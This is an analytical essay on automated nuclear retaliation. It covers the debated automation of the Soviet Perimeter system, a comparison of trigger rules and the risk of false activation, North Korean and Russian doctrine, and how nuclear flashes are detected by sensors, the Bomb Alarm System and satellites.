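# Trigger conditions and false activation in automated nuclear retaliation

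## Automated retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

An automated nuclear retaliation system uses sensors, communication links and launch equipment to issue or relay an order for a nuclear strike when certain conditions hold, without a new decision by national leaders. The best-known example is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers began developing in the 1970s and Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Specialists agree that Perimeter could carry a launch order to missiles across the Soviet Union after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command, but they disagree about whether a machine or a person would have given the order.

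Deterrence depends on an attacker believing that the victim will retaliate, but in most nuclear states only a president or a small group can order a nuclear strike. If an attack kills those people or cuts their communications with their forces, hundreds of missiles may remain undamaged in their silos with nobody able to fire them. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. The motive for an automated system is to ensure retaliation even then, which removes much of the attacker's reason to attempt decapitation.

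*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collects interviews with former Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. Almost all of them had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department, pointed to the American Pershing II missiles in Europe. Because they could not reach most Soviet missile fields, he thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

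An automated retaliation system can do nothing until a person switches it on, which is called *arming*. Once armed, the system acts when its sensor readings meet a *trigger condition*, such as several nuclear explosions on home territory together with silence from the capital. In a *false activation*, the system acts although no nuclear attack has decapitated the leadership. In a *missed activation*, such an attack has occurred and the system does nothing. Designers cannot easily reduce both risks at once. Requiring more evidence makes false activations less likely but missed activations more likely, because the explosions in a real attack destroy the sensors that should report them.

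### Launching on warning or after detonation

A country under missile attack can launch on warning, firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead explodes, or it can retaliate after detonation, waiting until it has confirmed nuclear explosions on its own territory.

The two policies need different evidence. Launch on warning depends on satellites that see rocket exhaust and radars that track objects in flight, and the decision must be made before the missiles land. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that Soviet satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, radar would confirm the trajectories about 14 minutes before the first explosion, and an order from Moscow would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General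 Staff on doctrine, told Hines and colleagues that flocks of geese had caused some false alarms in such sensors.

A government that retaliates only after a detonation can rely on physical effects at known places inside the country: light, blast, ground shock and radiation. These are much better evidence of an attack than a radar track. But waiting for them is risky, because the first warheads may well land on the capital and kill the leaders before they can order retaliation. An automated system of the Soviet kind is meant to make retaliation possible even then.

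The Soviet Union mostly chose to wait for detonations before ordering retaliation, according to the history reconstructed in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In the second half of the 1960s, missile design bureaus disagreed over strategy, and a government commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating. Planners considered launch on warning then and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide. In the early 1980s the military began moving to "launch from under attack", in which the order still comes only after detonations, but the missiles launch while more warheads are arriving.

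Some of the Soviet witnesses remembered it differently. Korobushin said that the main objective had been a control system able to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist with more than 30 years in the industry, told Hines and colleagues that the basic position was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not trust Soviet equipment to survive an attack and respond. The accounts may conflict partly because some describe what the equipment could do and others describe what the leaders intended. Podvig accepts that launch on warning was technically possible but argues that it would have been extremely risky and that the leadership was under little pressure to rely on it. One Soviet document suggests a reason for this, since it shows that the military expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive but reckoned that those could still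 destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### How Perimeter would have worked

In peacetime, the Soviet missile force's combat systems were physically incapable of executing a launch order until the national leadership sent what Podvig calls the preliminary command. If early-warning sensors reported an attack and the General Staff's command centre validated the alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call over a dedicated network named Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary (today the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed on a course of action, they would send the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget.

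The preliminary command opens the channels along which a launch order could later travel, and it authorises at least one backup centre, the reserve command post, to issue that order under certain conditions. Sending it therefore arms Perimeter. Because it is not a launch order, Podvig writes, the threshold for sending it is "not prohibitively high", and an alarm like the false one of September 1983 could have started the process.

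The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they could still decide not to respond. Podvig thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident. Danilevich similarly told Hines and colleagues that official statements promised full retaliation for even one American weapon, but that in reality "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

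If the leaders were silent, the matter passed to the reserve command post. It had to confirm the nuclear explosions, and it had to establish the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Put as a rule, the launch order needed all of the following:

- the preliminary command, already received;
- confirmed nuclear explosions;
- loss of the national leadership and of the central command post.

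Public sources do not give this rule's thresholds, such as how many explosions it required or how long a silence had to last.

If the conditions were met, the reserve post would launch Perimeter's command missiles, which would broadcast the launch order by radio to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes flights of about 30 minutes on paths that cross all the missile fields of the former Soviet Union.

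Blair also describes a full rehearsal on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had sent an enabling message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the rockets worked and that an order could reach a missile without its local crew's help. It is weaker evidence about the trigger, because there were no nuclear explosions for the station to detect.

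Soviet designers worried about unintended launches. In a 2002 interview with Podvig, Gennady Khromov recalled a design criterion that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But an unauthorised launch is one without a valid order. A false activation would produce a valid order, including the codes that unlock the missiles, so barriers against a rogue crew would not stop it.

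### Whether a machine or a crew gives the order

Blair's *New York Times* article brought the idea of an automatic Soviet trigger to a wide public. It drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who corroborated key details. In Blair's account, electronic devices at the radio station detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. The apparatus then forms and transmits the launch order. A small team has to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else is "totally automated".

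Korobushin had made a stronger claim in December 1992. He told Hines that a system was in place that would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off by accident, Korobushin answered that the system was switched off and would be turned on only in a crisis. Hines had asked him about Presidential Directive 59, an American order on nuclear strategy that analysts associated with early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand to show that such strikes would be futile, so he had a reason to make it sound certain.

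Danilevich, interviewed four days later, seems to contradict himself within a few minutes. He first told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union had built a system in which a missile gave the signal for automatic use of the remaining weapons once seismic activity showed a massive hit. He said the United States had the same thing earlier. Hines objected that someone had to push a button to launch the American version, a Minuteman missile carrying a radio transmitter. Danilevich agreed: "The missile was launched and the signal was transmitted automatically." He was then asked about systems that would guarantee retaliation if the leadership were dead. He said that the idea had existed, that it was very dangerous because it could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that it "was rejected and it was not developed in practice".

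The two answers are consistent if Danilevich was talking about two pieces of equipment, a rocket that automatically relays an order after somebody launches it and a detector that launches the rocket. On that reading, the Soviet Union built the relay rocket but rejected the detector. The transcript is too unclear to settle the question, and his remark about seismic activity is hard to reconcile with this reading unless a person was looking at the seismic data. However, the transcript comes from a tape, which the interviewers ranked above the written notes they relied on for Korobushin and Surikov.

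The testimony of Surikov, who had been closest to the hardware, supports the split. He told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, which would use seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Surikov said that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told Hines that the system was in place, and that the trigger mechanism "was never realized".

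A document from the time supports the same conclusion and is stronger evidence than any of these recollections. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) includes an extract from a 1985 Central Committee paper by Oleg Belyakov, head of the party's Military Industry Department. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that top commanders would activate in a crisis, with notification to the adversary. He is unlikely to have complained if the Soviet Union had tested such a system the previous November. The paper is also consistent with Surikov's account that the military industry favoured the system and the General Staff opposed it.

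Valery Yarynich, a Strategic Rocket Forces officer who worked on Perimeter, described a duty crew in the reserve post who would make the final decision. Blair also describes a crew there, but the two disagree about whether the crew could refuse to launch. Yarynich's 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, is one of Podvig's main sources for the launch procedure.

In a 2006 post, Podvig stated flatly that Perimeter is a communication system and never had an automatic response. Replying to a reader who quoted a different article by Blair, he said that Blair had confused missiles that can launch without local crews with a machine that decides on retaliation. Podvig is more careful in his 2025 paper, where he writes that it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had. He still concludes from the Soviet documents that the automatic mode was an idea discussed in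 the 1980s that lacked sufficient support among the leadership. He also concludes that the command system never operated in that mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

That is the best-supported reading of the evidence, but it is not certain, because the Soviet record is thin and none of these witnesses produced design documents. On this reading, Perimeter still counts as an automated retaliation system, because the officers in the reserve post would have acted on authority given earlier, checking whether a short list of conditions held, without a fresh decision by national leaders. They might have hesitated where a circuit would not, but they would have relied on much the same readings, which could have misled them too.

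### The case for automation

Supporters of automation argue that certain retaliation deters better than likely retaliation, and that certainty gives leaders less reason to fire early on an ambiguous warning. Yarynich defended Perimeter partly on the second ground. Others cite shrinking decision times, as Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin did in 2019 when they proposed an American system of the same type. To guard against accidents, Belyakov's proposal relied on activating the system only in a crisis and telling the adversary about it. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how such threats look to their targets, using survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public about a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could increase credibility and the willingness to back down, as advocates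 would predict. The public also thought that automated threats were more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, but the members of parliament did not. The experiments measured perceptions rather than how often a real system would misfire, but they suggest that politicians may be less restrained by fear of accidents than public concern would imply.

Danilevich objected that there were other ways to guarantee retaliation. He told Hines and colleagues that the Soviets had relied on a reserve of mobile and submarine missiles that an enemy practically could not destroy, and on several command centres that could each send the launch order. Planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

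### Russian and American practice today

Little is public about how Russia would now handle an attack on its leadership. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, and in July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Neither statement makes clear who or what would give the order. Published doctrine has moved towards earlier launch. The 2020 version, as Podvig reports, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the November 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this wording clearly allows launch on warning, but may have been written to keep an attacker guessing. The conditions that led Soviet planners to wait for detonations have not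 changed, and he suspects the basic procedure has not either.

The United States has no publicly known automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control such decisions. Earlier, the United States guarded against decapitation by giving military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation. Blair wrote that they held this authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed in 1993 that they still did. The conditions for using it were loss of communications with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil, which were close to Perimeter's conditions.

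## What exactly the machine must conclude

The officers in Perimeter's reserve command post would have worked from a short list of conditions. A fully automatic system needs such a list in a form that a computer can evaluate. Its designers want it to act when a nuclear attack and decapitation have occurred, which sounds like one fact or perhaps two. It contains at least seven claims:

1. A nuclear explosion happened.
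2. It happened on home territory.
3. The weapon was foreign.
4. Somebody set it off on purpose.
5. The attack was large enough to warrant the planned reply.
6. The attacker was the state that the missiles will hit.
7. Nobody entitled to decide on a reply is alive and able to do so.

Sensors can provide indirect evidence of a nuclear explosion and its location. They record a flash, a tremor, a pressure wave or a rise in radiation, from which the designer has to infer a nuclear explosion. The location is easier to infer because the designer knows where the sensors are.

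Sensors that detect a nuclear explosion help much less with determining where the weapon came from. A warhead that explodes at a missile base gives off much the same light and ground shock whether it flew in from abroad or was already there. Radioactive debris can reveal something about a weapon's design, but laboratories need far longer to analyse it than a retaliation system would have. Radar might have tracked an incoming missile, but it would not have tracked a bomb that arrived by lorry.

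No instrument detects whether an explosion was deliberate. The usual substitute is to count explosions, since one could easily be an accident and 40 almost certainly could not. The Soviet early-warning system similarly sorted its alarms by size, and Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples of its threat levels.

Even a perfect count would not show whether an attack warranted the planned reply, because that is a judgement about what the country ought to do. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study the US Congress requested, divides an American nuclear decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and comparing courses of action, and directing the forces. An automated system assesses the situation and directs the forces during the attack, but its designers developed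 and compared the courses of action beforehand, perhaps years earlier, for an attack they had to imagine. The study also describes three reasons for using nuclear weapons quickly: to re-establish deterrence after an enemy strike, to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy uses them, and to fire one's own before losing them or the means of commanding them. These reasons could easily require different targets, but a system with one stored plan would launch the same strike in every case.

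The last claim on the list is a negative one about a group of people, so someone must first define the group. It is one person if a single leader has sole authority, or everyone in the line of succession if there is one. The available evidence is silence, which is also possible when leaders are alive.

### Three rules and some hard cases

Let *N* be the number of nuclear explosions that the sensors confirm on home territory within some period, such as an hour, and let *T* be the time since the last valid message from the leadership. Three simple trigger conditions are then:

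- **Any detonation:** act if *N* ≥ 1.
- **Several detonations:** act if *N* ≥ *n*, where *n* is a fixed number greater than one.
- **Several detonations plus silence:** act if *N* ≥ *n* and *T* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a fixed waiting time.

Each rule is stricter than the one above it, so any situation that satisfies a rule also satisfies all the rules above it. Moving down the list can therefore only reduce false activations and increase missed ones.

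The table applies the rules to six hard cases, and to a seventh that shows the drawback of being strict. In every case, the system is assumed to be armed and every sensor to work perfectly, so any mistake comes from the rule itself.

| Case | Should the system act? | Any detonation | Several detonations | Several detonations plus silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign missile arrives by accident | No | Acts | Does not act, unless the missile carries several warheads | Does not act, unless several warheads explode and the leaders also fall silent |
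| One of the country's own weapons explodes by accident | No | Acts | Does not act | Does not act |
| A terrorist bomb in the capital kills the leaders | No | Acts | Does not act | Does not act |
| A third state makes a large nuclear attack and kills the leaders | Not against the planned target | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Conventional weapons kill the leaders | No, unless national policy calls for a nuclear reply | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act |
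| Leaders survive a large nuclear attack and choose not to reply | No | Acts | Acts | Does not act while their messages get through |
| One enemy warhead destroys the capital and kills the leaders | Yes | Acts | Does not act | Does not act |

The any-detonation rule performs badly and departs from what Soviet leaders would probably have done. They might not have retaliated after a single explosion, according to Podvig's interview with Khromov, and Danilevich's recollection supports this. Podvig also judges that an accidental explosion of a country's own weapon would in most cases probably not lead to escalation. That seems right if people have time to find out what happened, but under the any-detonation rule the same accident would start a nuclear war.

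These are recollections, and "might not" falls short of a policy. They also do not include the number of explosions at which the Soviet leaders would have retaliated. Perhaps nobody ever set one, because the leaders expected to be able to discuss it.

Requiring several explosions rules out most accidents, although one mistaken launch of a missile with multiple warheads can produce several explosions. The last row shows the drawback, which is that the system would not respond if a single enemy warhead destroyed the capital. The sensors would report one explosion and then silence, just as they would after a terrorist bomb in the same place, so no rule based only on those readings can distinguish the two. A designer worried about a single decapitating missile might choose a fourth rule, one explosion plus silence, but the system would then also retaliate after the terrorist bomb. Separating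 the two cases takes evidence of where the weapon came from, such as a radar track. That makes the system depend on early-warning sensors again, which waiting for a detonation was supposed to avoid.

All three rules fail if a third state attacks, because none of them includes a term for the attacker's identity. Adjusting *n* or *t* cannot fix this. The missiles would hit a country that had done nothing, yet the usual definition would not count this as a false activation, since a nuclear attack and decapitation really had occurred. Soviet designers could more or less assume that a massive attack would be American, but that assumption is weaker in a world with nine nuclear-armed states.

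Only the rule with a silence condition lets surviving leaders decide whether to retaliate, and only for as long as they can get a message through. Chambers and colleagues write that a president always has the option of not using nuclear weapons and continuing to gather information, although they add that in some circumstances holding back could leave the United States in a graver situation. The two rules based only on counting explosions remove that option, because they would trigger retaliation even if a surviving government had decided against it.

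### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea wrote a trigger of this general kind into its law on nuclear forces, enacted on 8 September 2022. If "an attack by hostile forces" endangers the country's nuclear "command and control system", North Korea must strike back with nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, quotes and analyses the law.

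This wording requires very little compared with the seven claims. It requires an attack, but not a nuclear explosion. A separate list in the law, of situations that permit nuclear use, includes a "nuclear or non-nuclear attack by hostile forces" on the leadership, according to the German broadcaster DW. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* shows that the list also includes some attacks that are only imminent. The list makes it hard to read "attack" in the automatic clause as meaning only a nuclear one. The clause doesn't require decapitation either, because a command system can be in danger while it still works and Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, is alive and able to use it.

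The breadth makes sense given what North Korea fears. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, presumes that the clause is meant to deter South Korea's "Massive Punishment and Retaliation" plan, which uses conventional weapons against the North's leaders and main military facilities. So the one case in the table where none of the three rules would trigger is probably the case that the North Korean drafters had most in mind. This would be a serious problem for an engineer, because the North Korean trigger relies on the claims that sensors are worst at supporting. Without a nuclear explosion, there is no nuclear flash or fallout to detect, and the only evidence is broken communications and conventional blasts, which are common in any war.

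Choosing the target is no easier. On Lee's reading, the strike would hit hostile forces, including the origin of the provocation and the enemy's command centre, so a person or machine must determine where the provocation came from. But 38 North expected the prepared order to send missiles from pre-designated sites to pre-assigned targets. These accounts are compatible only if the attacker is the expected one.

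It is also unclear whether "automatically" refers to a machine. The 38 North article compares five ways Kim could pass on launch authority and finds the law closest to one it calls "automatic". In that model, Kim gives his commanders a pre-recorded or pre-programmed order when he fears an attack is about to remove him. The law also says that a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, assists him from the decision to its execution. 38 North took this as a sign of humans in the loop, but still thought the policy leaned towards a pre-planned operation that surviving leaders would not review.

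Lee went further and likened the arrangement to Perimeter, which the APLN commentary describes as launching its command missile automatically. The Soviet documents are evidence against that description, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Lee also thinks North Korea will probably try to build its own Perimeter in the long term, and points out that the country's early-warning system is weak. Neither analysis reports any sensors connected to a launch mechanism.

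### The 2026 constitution

The text has since changed, though the trigger may not have. North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, according to a South Korean newspaper cited in *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea published the full text in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) notes that the publication confirmed the changes reported earlier. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's highest policy-making body. Under the article, the chairman "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state nuclear command organisation.

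Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans, and traces them to the 2022 law. But a 2022 piece on the same website found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor.

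The disagreement matters for a trigger condition because it determines whose deaths the system must establish. If only Kim can decide, his death is enough to show that nobody is left to decide. If he has delegated his authority to an organisation, the system would also need evidence about the organisation's members. Delegation also weakens the case for an automatic strike, since there may be people who can still assess the situation and decide.

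Article 89 does not itself specify when the delegated authority would take effect. In May 2026, The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted a "revised" version of the automatic clause. It is nearly identical to the 2022 version, which suggests that the trigger wording has changed little.

### Russia's "reliable data"

Russia's published doctrine applies earlier, while weapons are still in flight. The 2020 clause on ballistic missiles and the 2024 clause on a "massive launch" of air and space weapons both require "reliable data", but not an explosion or the loss of any leader. The 2020 wording, as Podvig quotes it, does not mention nuclear warheads, so conventional ballistic missiles fired at a Russian ally would seem to satisfy it.

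Most of the difficulty lies in the word "reliable". A computer can check whether two independent sensors agree, or whether an estimated probability exceeds 99.9 percent, but the clause specifies no such test. It doesn't define "massive" either. Soviet engineers must have defined the word somehow, because "a massive launch" was one of the threat levels in their warning system. Podvig thinks the system may have passed such alarms up automatically, with lower command centres evaluating them afterwards. But the number of missiles that counted as a massive launch is not public, and we can only guess whether the doctrine uses the same number.

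The two countries' texts also differ in whether a strike is mandatory. The North Korean clause states that a strike "shall" follow, while Russia only reserves the right to use nuclear weapons. A leader can decide on the day whether to exercise that right, but a program needs a rule for whether to act on each possible set of readings. To automate the Russian clause, somebody would have to settle in advance a choice that the text leaves open, possibly on purpose.

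### What a programmer would have to add

To turn the North Korean clause into working code, a programmer would have to define each of its terms. The "command and control system" would become a list of people, bunkers, cables and transmitters, with a rule for how much of the list has to fail before the whole is "in danger". No sensor detects hostility, so "an attack by hostile forces" would become something measurable, such as a number of explosions at listed sites. "Immediately" would need a time limit to set how long the program waits for a second report and whether it treats two explosions an hour apart as the same attack. The operation plan would need target lists and, if the country has more than one possible enemy, a test for choosing between them.

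The programmer would then have to deal with matters the clause doesn't address, such as missing data. A sensor that stops reporting may have a flat battery, or a warhead may have just destroyed it. If the program records "no explosion", a heavy attack could disable the sensors needed to confirm it, causing a missed activation. If the program records "explosion", a power cut counts towards the threshold. If it records "unknown", somebody has to decide how many unknowns can stand in for a confirmed explosion.

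The programmer must also specify whose message can cancel the process, how the system checks that the message is genuine, and what happens if a surviving minister asks for more time while the defence chief wants to proceed.

Chambers and colleagues recommend that the United States set specific information requirements and timelines for post-attack assessment in advance, which should make the assessment quicker and more reliable. This is sensible advice for human decision-makers, but an automated system has only the checklist to go on, whereas a president can set it aside when it does not fit the situation.

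An engineer could fill few of these gaps by looking up technical details. Setting the threshold at three explosions rather than ten determines whether a country that has suffered four and lost its government will retaliate, perhaps killing millions of people. Whoever picks the number is making part of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the leaders who approved the wording of the condition may never have considered that number.

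### Whether the rule only has to deter

A defender of automation could reply that the system doesn't need such a precise rule to serve its purpose, which is to prevent decapitation. The attacker only has to believe that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation. A government planning a first strike with hundreds of warheads would not care whether the threshold was three explosions or ten, or how the system would respond to a terrorist bomb. If the threat of retaliation deters the strike, the system never has to apply the rule. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* likewise interprets the automatic clause as a demonstration that a decapitation strike would not neutralise the country's nuclear options. Some vagueness might even help, because an attacker could use a published threshold to work out how much it could do without triggering retaliation.

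I think this reply is largely right about a massive, deliberate attack by the expected enemy.

All three rules in the table would act in that case, the one that most worried Soviet planners. But deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack. When a country's own warhead explodes by accident, or a foreign missile strays, nobody has weighed the risk of retaliation, so the threat cannot have prevented the event. What happens next depends entirely on the rule. A third state also has little reason to fear retaliation if the stored plan aims the missiles at another country.

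A government can describe the trigger vaguely in public, but the program must contain a definite threshold. The government could threaten to retaliate in a broad range of cases and install a stricter rule. This would lower the risk of false activation, but the system would not retaliate in some of the cases the threat covers.

The threat may not work even on its intended audience. 38 North doubted that an automatic arrangement would deter decapitation if adversaries thought it might break down under the stress of war. In that case, Kim could feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them. The 2022 article also argued that such an arrangement suits only a strategy of maximum destruction, with little regard for what comes next. Chambers and colleagues want American forces to offer options for ending a war with the least possible damage if deterrence fails, and a single stored response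 does not provide those options.

"Good enough" also needs a numerical limit on how often the rule may misfire for a given gain in deterrence. The quoted North Korean and Russian clauses contain no such figure. The Soviet designers' asteroid comparison provided one, but only for unauthorised launches.

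## Detecting the flash of a nuclear explosion

A retaliation system that waits for detonations must first establish that a nuclear explosion has happened on home territory. Its fastest *indicator*, or measurable sign used as evidence, is light. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice in quick succession. Every indicator has *mimics*, events other than a nuclear attack that produce the same reading, but the double flash has fewer than most.

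### Why there are two peaks

According to *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979), the explosion heats the remains of the bomb to about 10 million degrees within a microsecond of detonation. Radiation from the bomb heats the nearest few metres of air to about a million degrees. This fireball expands behind a shock front, a thin shell of compressed air that glows intensely but blocks visible light from inside. The total light depends on the shell's area and how brightly each part of it glows, so it increases at first because the area grows faster than the surface dims. The light fades once cooling dims the surface faster than the area grows.

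The second peak occurs when the shell cools enough to become transparent and light from the hotter air inside escapes. The fireball brightens again, then fades as the interior cools. This peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries about 99 percent of the radiated energy. The bomb's design hardly affects the pattern, because the fireball soon contains far more air than bomb material. The pattern holds for explosions below an altitude of about 30 km.

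Barasch gives the timing for a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952. The first peak came 0.3 milliseconds after detonation, the dip at 12 milliseconds and the second peak at about 130. Larger explosions take longer to go through the same stages. An approximation in the American handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977) gives the time of the second peak, in seconds, as

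*t* = 0.0417 × *W*^0.44

where *W* is the yield in kilotons. For 19 kilotons this comes to 0.15 seconds, close to the measured 0.13, and for a megaton it comes to almost 0.9 seconds. The first peak is so early that the interval between the peaks is nearly the same as *t*.

### What a bhangmeter measures

Engineers built an optical sensor called the bhangmeter to detect this pattern. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, by Wright and De Geer, describes the version on American Vela satellites, which used a silicon light sensor and began recording when the light passed set levels of brightness and rate of increase. That trigger only starts the recording, so an analyst or a program still has to examine how the brightness changed over the following second or so to decide whether the light was nuclear.

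The time of the dip, the width of the dip, the time of the second peak and the total light each give an estimate of the yield, so the estimates can be checked against one another. If one is 2 kilotons and another is 200, the light probably came from something other than a nuclear explosion. The United States was using the timing to measure yields by 1956. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency, airborne equipment at that year's Operation Redwing tests in the Pacific estimated yield from the interval between the burst and the second peak.

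Satellites can also record other signals from a nuclear explosion. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons produce a burst of radio waves called the electromagnetic pulse. Lightning produces radio pulses too, though they rise more slowly. X-rays and gamma rays are harder to confuse with weather, but the atmosphere absorbs them, so they reach a satellite only from explosions in space or very high in the air. They would therefore add little evidence about warheads exploding at missile silos or over a capital. Gamma rays can also come from natural sources. In the late 1960s, detectors on the Vela satellites picked up gamma-ray bursts that turned out to come from deep space.

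### The Bomb Alarm System

In the 1960s the United States built a network to detect nuclear explosions on its cities and bases, which is almost exactly what an automated retaliation system would need to do. The Air Force wanted this information quickly, partly to avoid launching missiles by mistake, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*. The telegraph company Western Union designed the system. The declassified *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems* records that it became operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at the missile-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska.

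*Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article in the technology history newsletter Computers Are Bad, describes a design with three sensors around each target, spaced evenly on a circle with a radius of 11 miles. The sensors were white aluminium cylinders, mostly mounted on telephone poles, with a lens on top that gathered light from every direction. The electronics inside checked for a pulse of light that was about as bright as the sun and lasted no more than a few hundredths of a second, followed by an equally bright pulse within the next second.

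The 11-mile distance gave a sensor time to report before the explosion destroyed it. Light covers that distance almost instantly, but a blast wave takes well over half a minute. The sensor needed a second or two to recognise the double flash and two more seconds to send its alarm. If the weapon missed the centre of the circle and landed on one of the sensors, the other two should still have had time to report.

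A programmer writing a trigger condition has to decide what a silent sensor means, and Western Union's engineers had a neat answer. A healthy sensor sent a continuous tone down its line. The system could then distinguish three states, which appeared as coloured lights at military headquarters:

- **Green:** the normal tone was present.
- **Yellow:** the tone had stopped, which meant a fault.
- **Red:** the sensor had replaced the tone with two different tones, one after the other, which meant a detonation.

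A cut cable or a dead sensor could produce a yellow light but not a red one. After a red alarm, the computer checked all the stations again and reported any that had turned yellow, probably because the blast had destroyed them. Those yellow lights were further evidence of an explosion. If there had been no red alarm, a yellow light was only a reason to send a technician. Each of the three sensors around a target reported through a different control centre, so the loss of one centre would not have hidden an attack.

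The museum states that the alarm "was not sensitive to lightning, sunlight, or electrical surges" and that its photocells reacted only to a nuclear flash. The design makes most of this believable. Sunlight changes too slowly to pass the timing test, an ordinary lightning stroke lacks the long second pulse, and a surge on the line would have had to reproduce two tones in the right order. But the museum gives no false-alarm rate, and the network had faults during its few years of service, including at Thule and during the 1965 blackout.

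The system also passed a test with a real nuclear explosion, which few other parts of nuclear command ever undergo. In July 1962, engineers placed three sensors around Small Boy, a small nuclear test in Nevada, and connected them to the operational network. The alarms appeared promptly at the Pentagon and two Air Force headquarters, according to Computers Are Bad. The engineers had made the sensors more sensitive than usual because the weapon was so small, so the test did not quite cover their normal settings.

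The Bomb Alarm System informed people but did not launch weapons. The US military also used flash detectors to operate machinery, but only for protection. *1960 Nuclear Blast Detector* (2020) describes a magazine's account of a device that responded to the flash and the gamma-ray burst by sealing a base before the blast wave arrived, and *Nuclear Bomb Alarm Systems* covers similar work by a US Army laboratory. A false alarm in such a device would have closed doors and valves unnecessarily.

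### Detection from satellites today

Satellites and better communications made the ground network unnecessary by the late 1960s. The present American system is the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System. To save money, it uses sensors mounted on satellites built for other purposes, mainly GPS navigation satellites and the Defense Support Program satellites, which carry infrared sensors to detect missile launches. The GPS satellites carry optical, X-ray and electromagnetic pulse sensors.

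GPS satellites are suited to detecting nuclear flashes because each has an accurate clock and a precisely known position, and several are above the horizon from anywhere on Earth. A computer can work out when and where a flash happened from its arrival times at four satellites. Requiring several satellites to detect the same flash also removes many false readings, since a speck of dust that hits one satellite cannot trigger a second satellite 20,000 km away. The rate of remaining false readings is not public.

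### Lightning, sunlight and meteors

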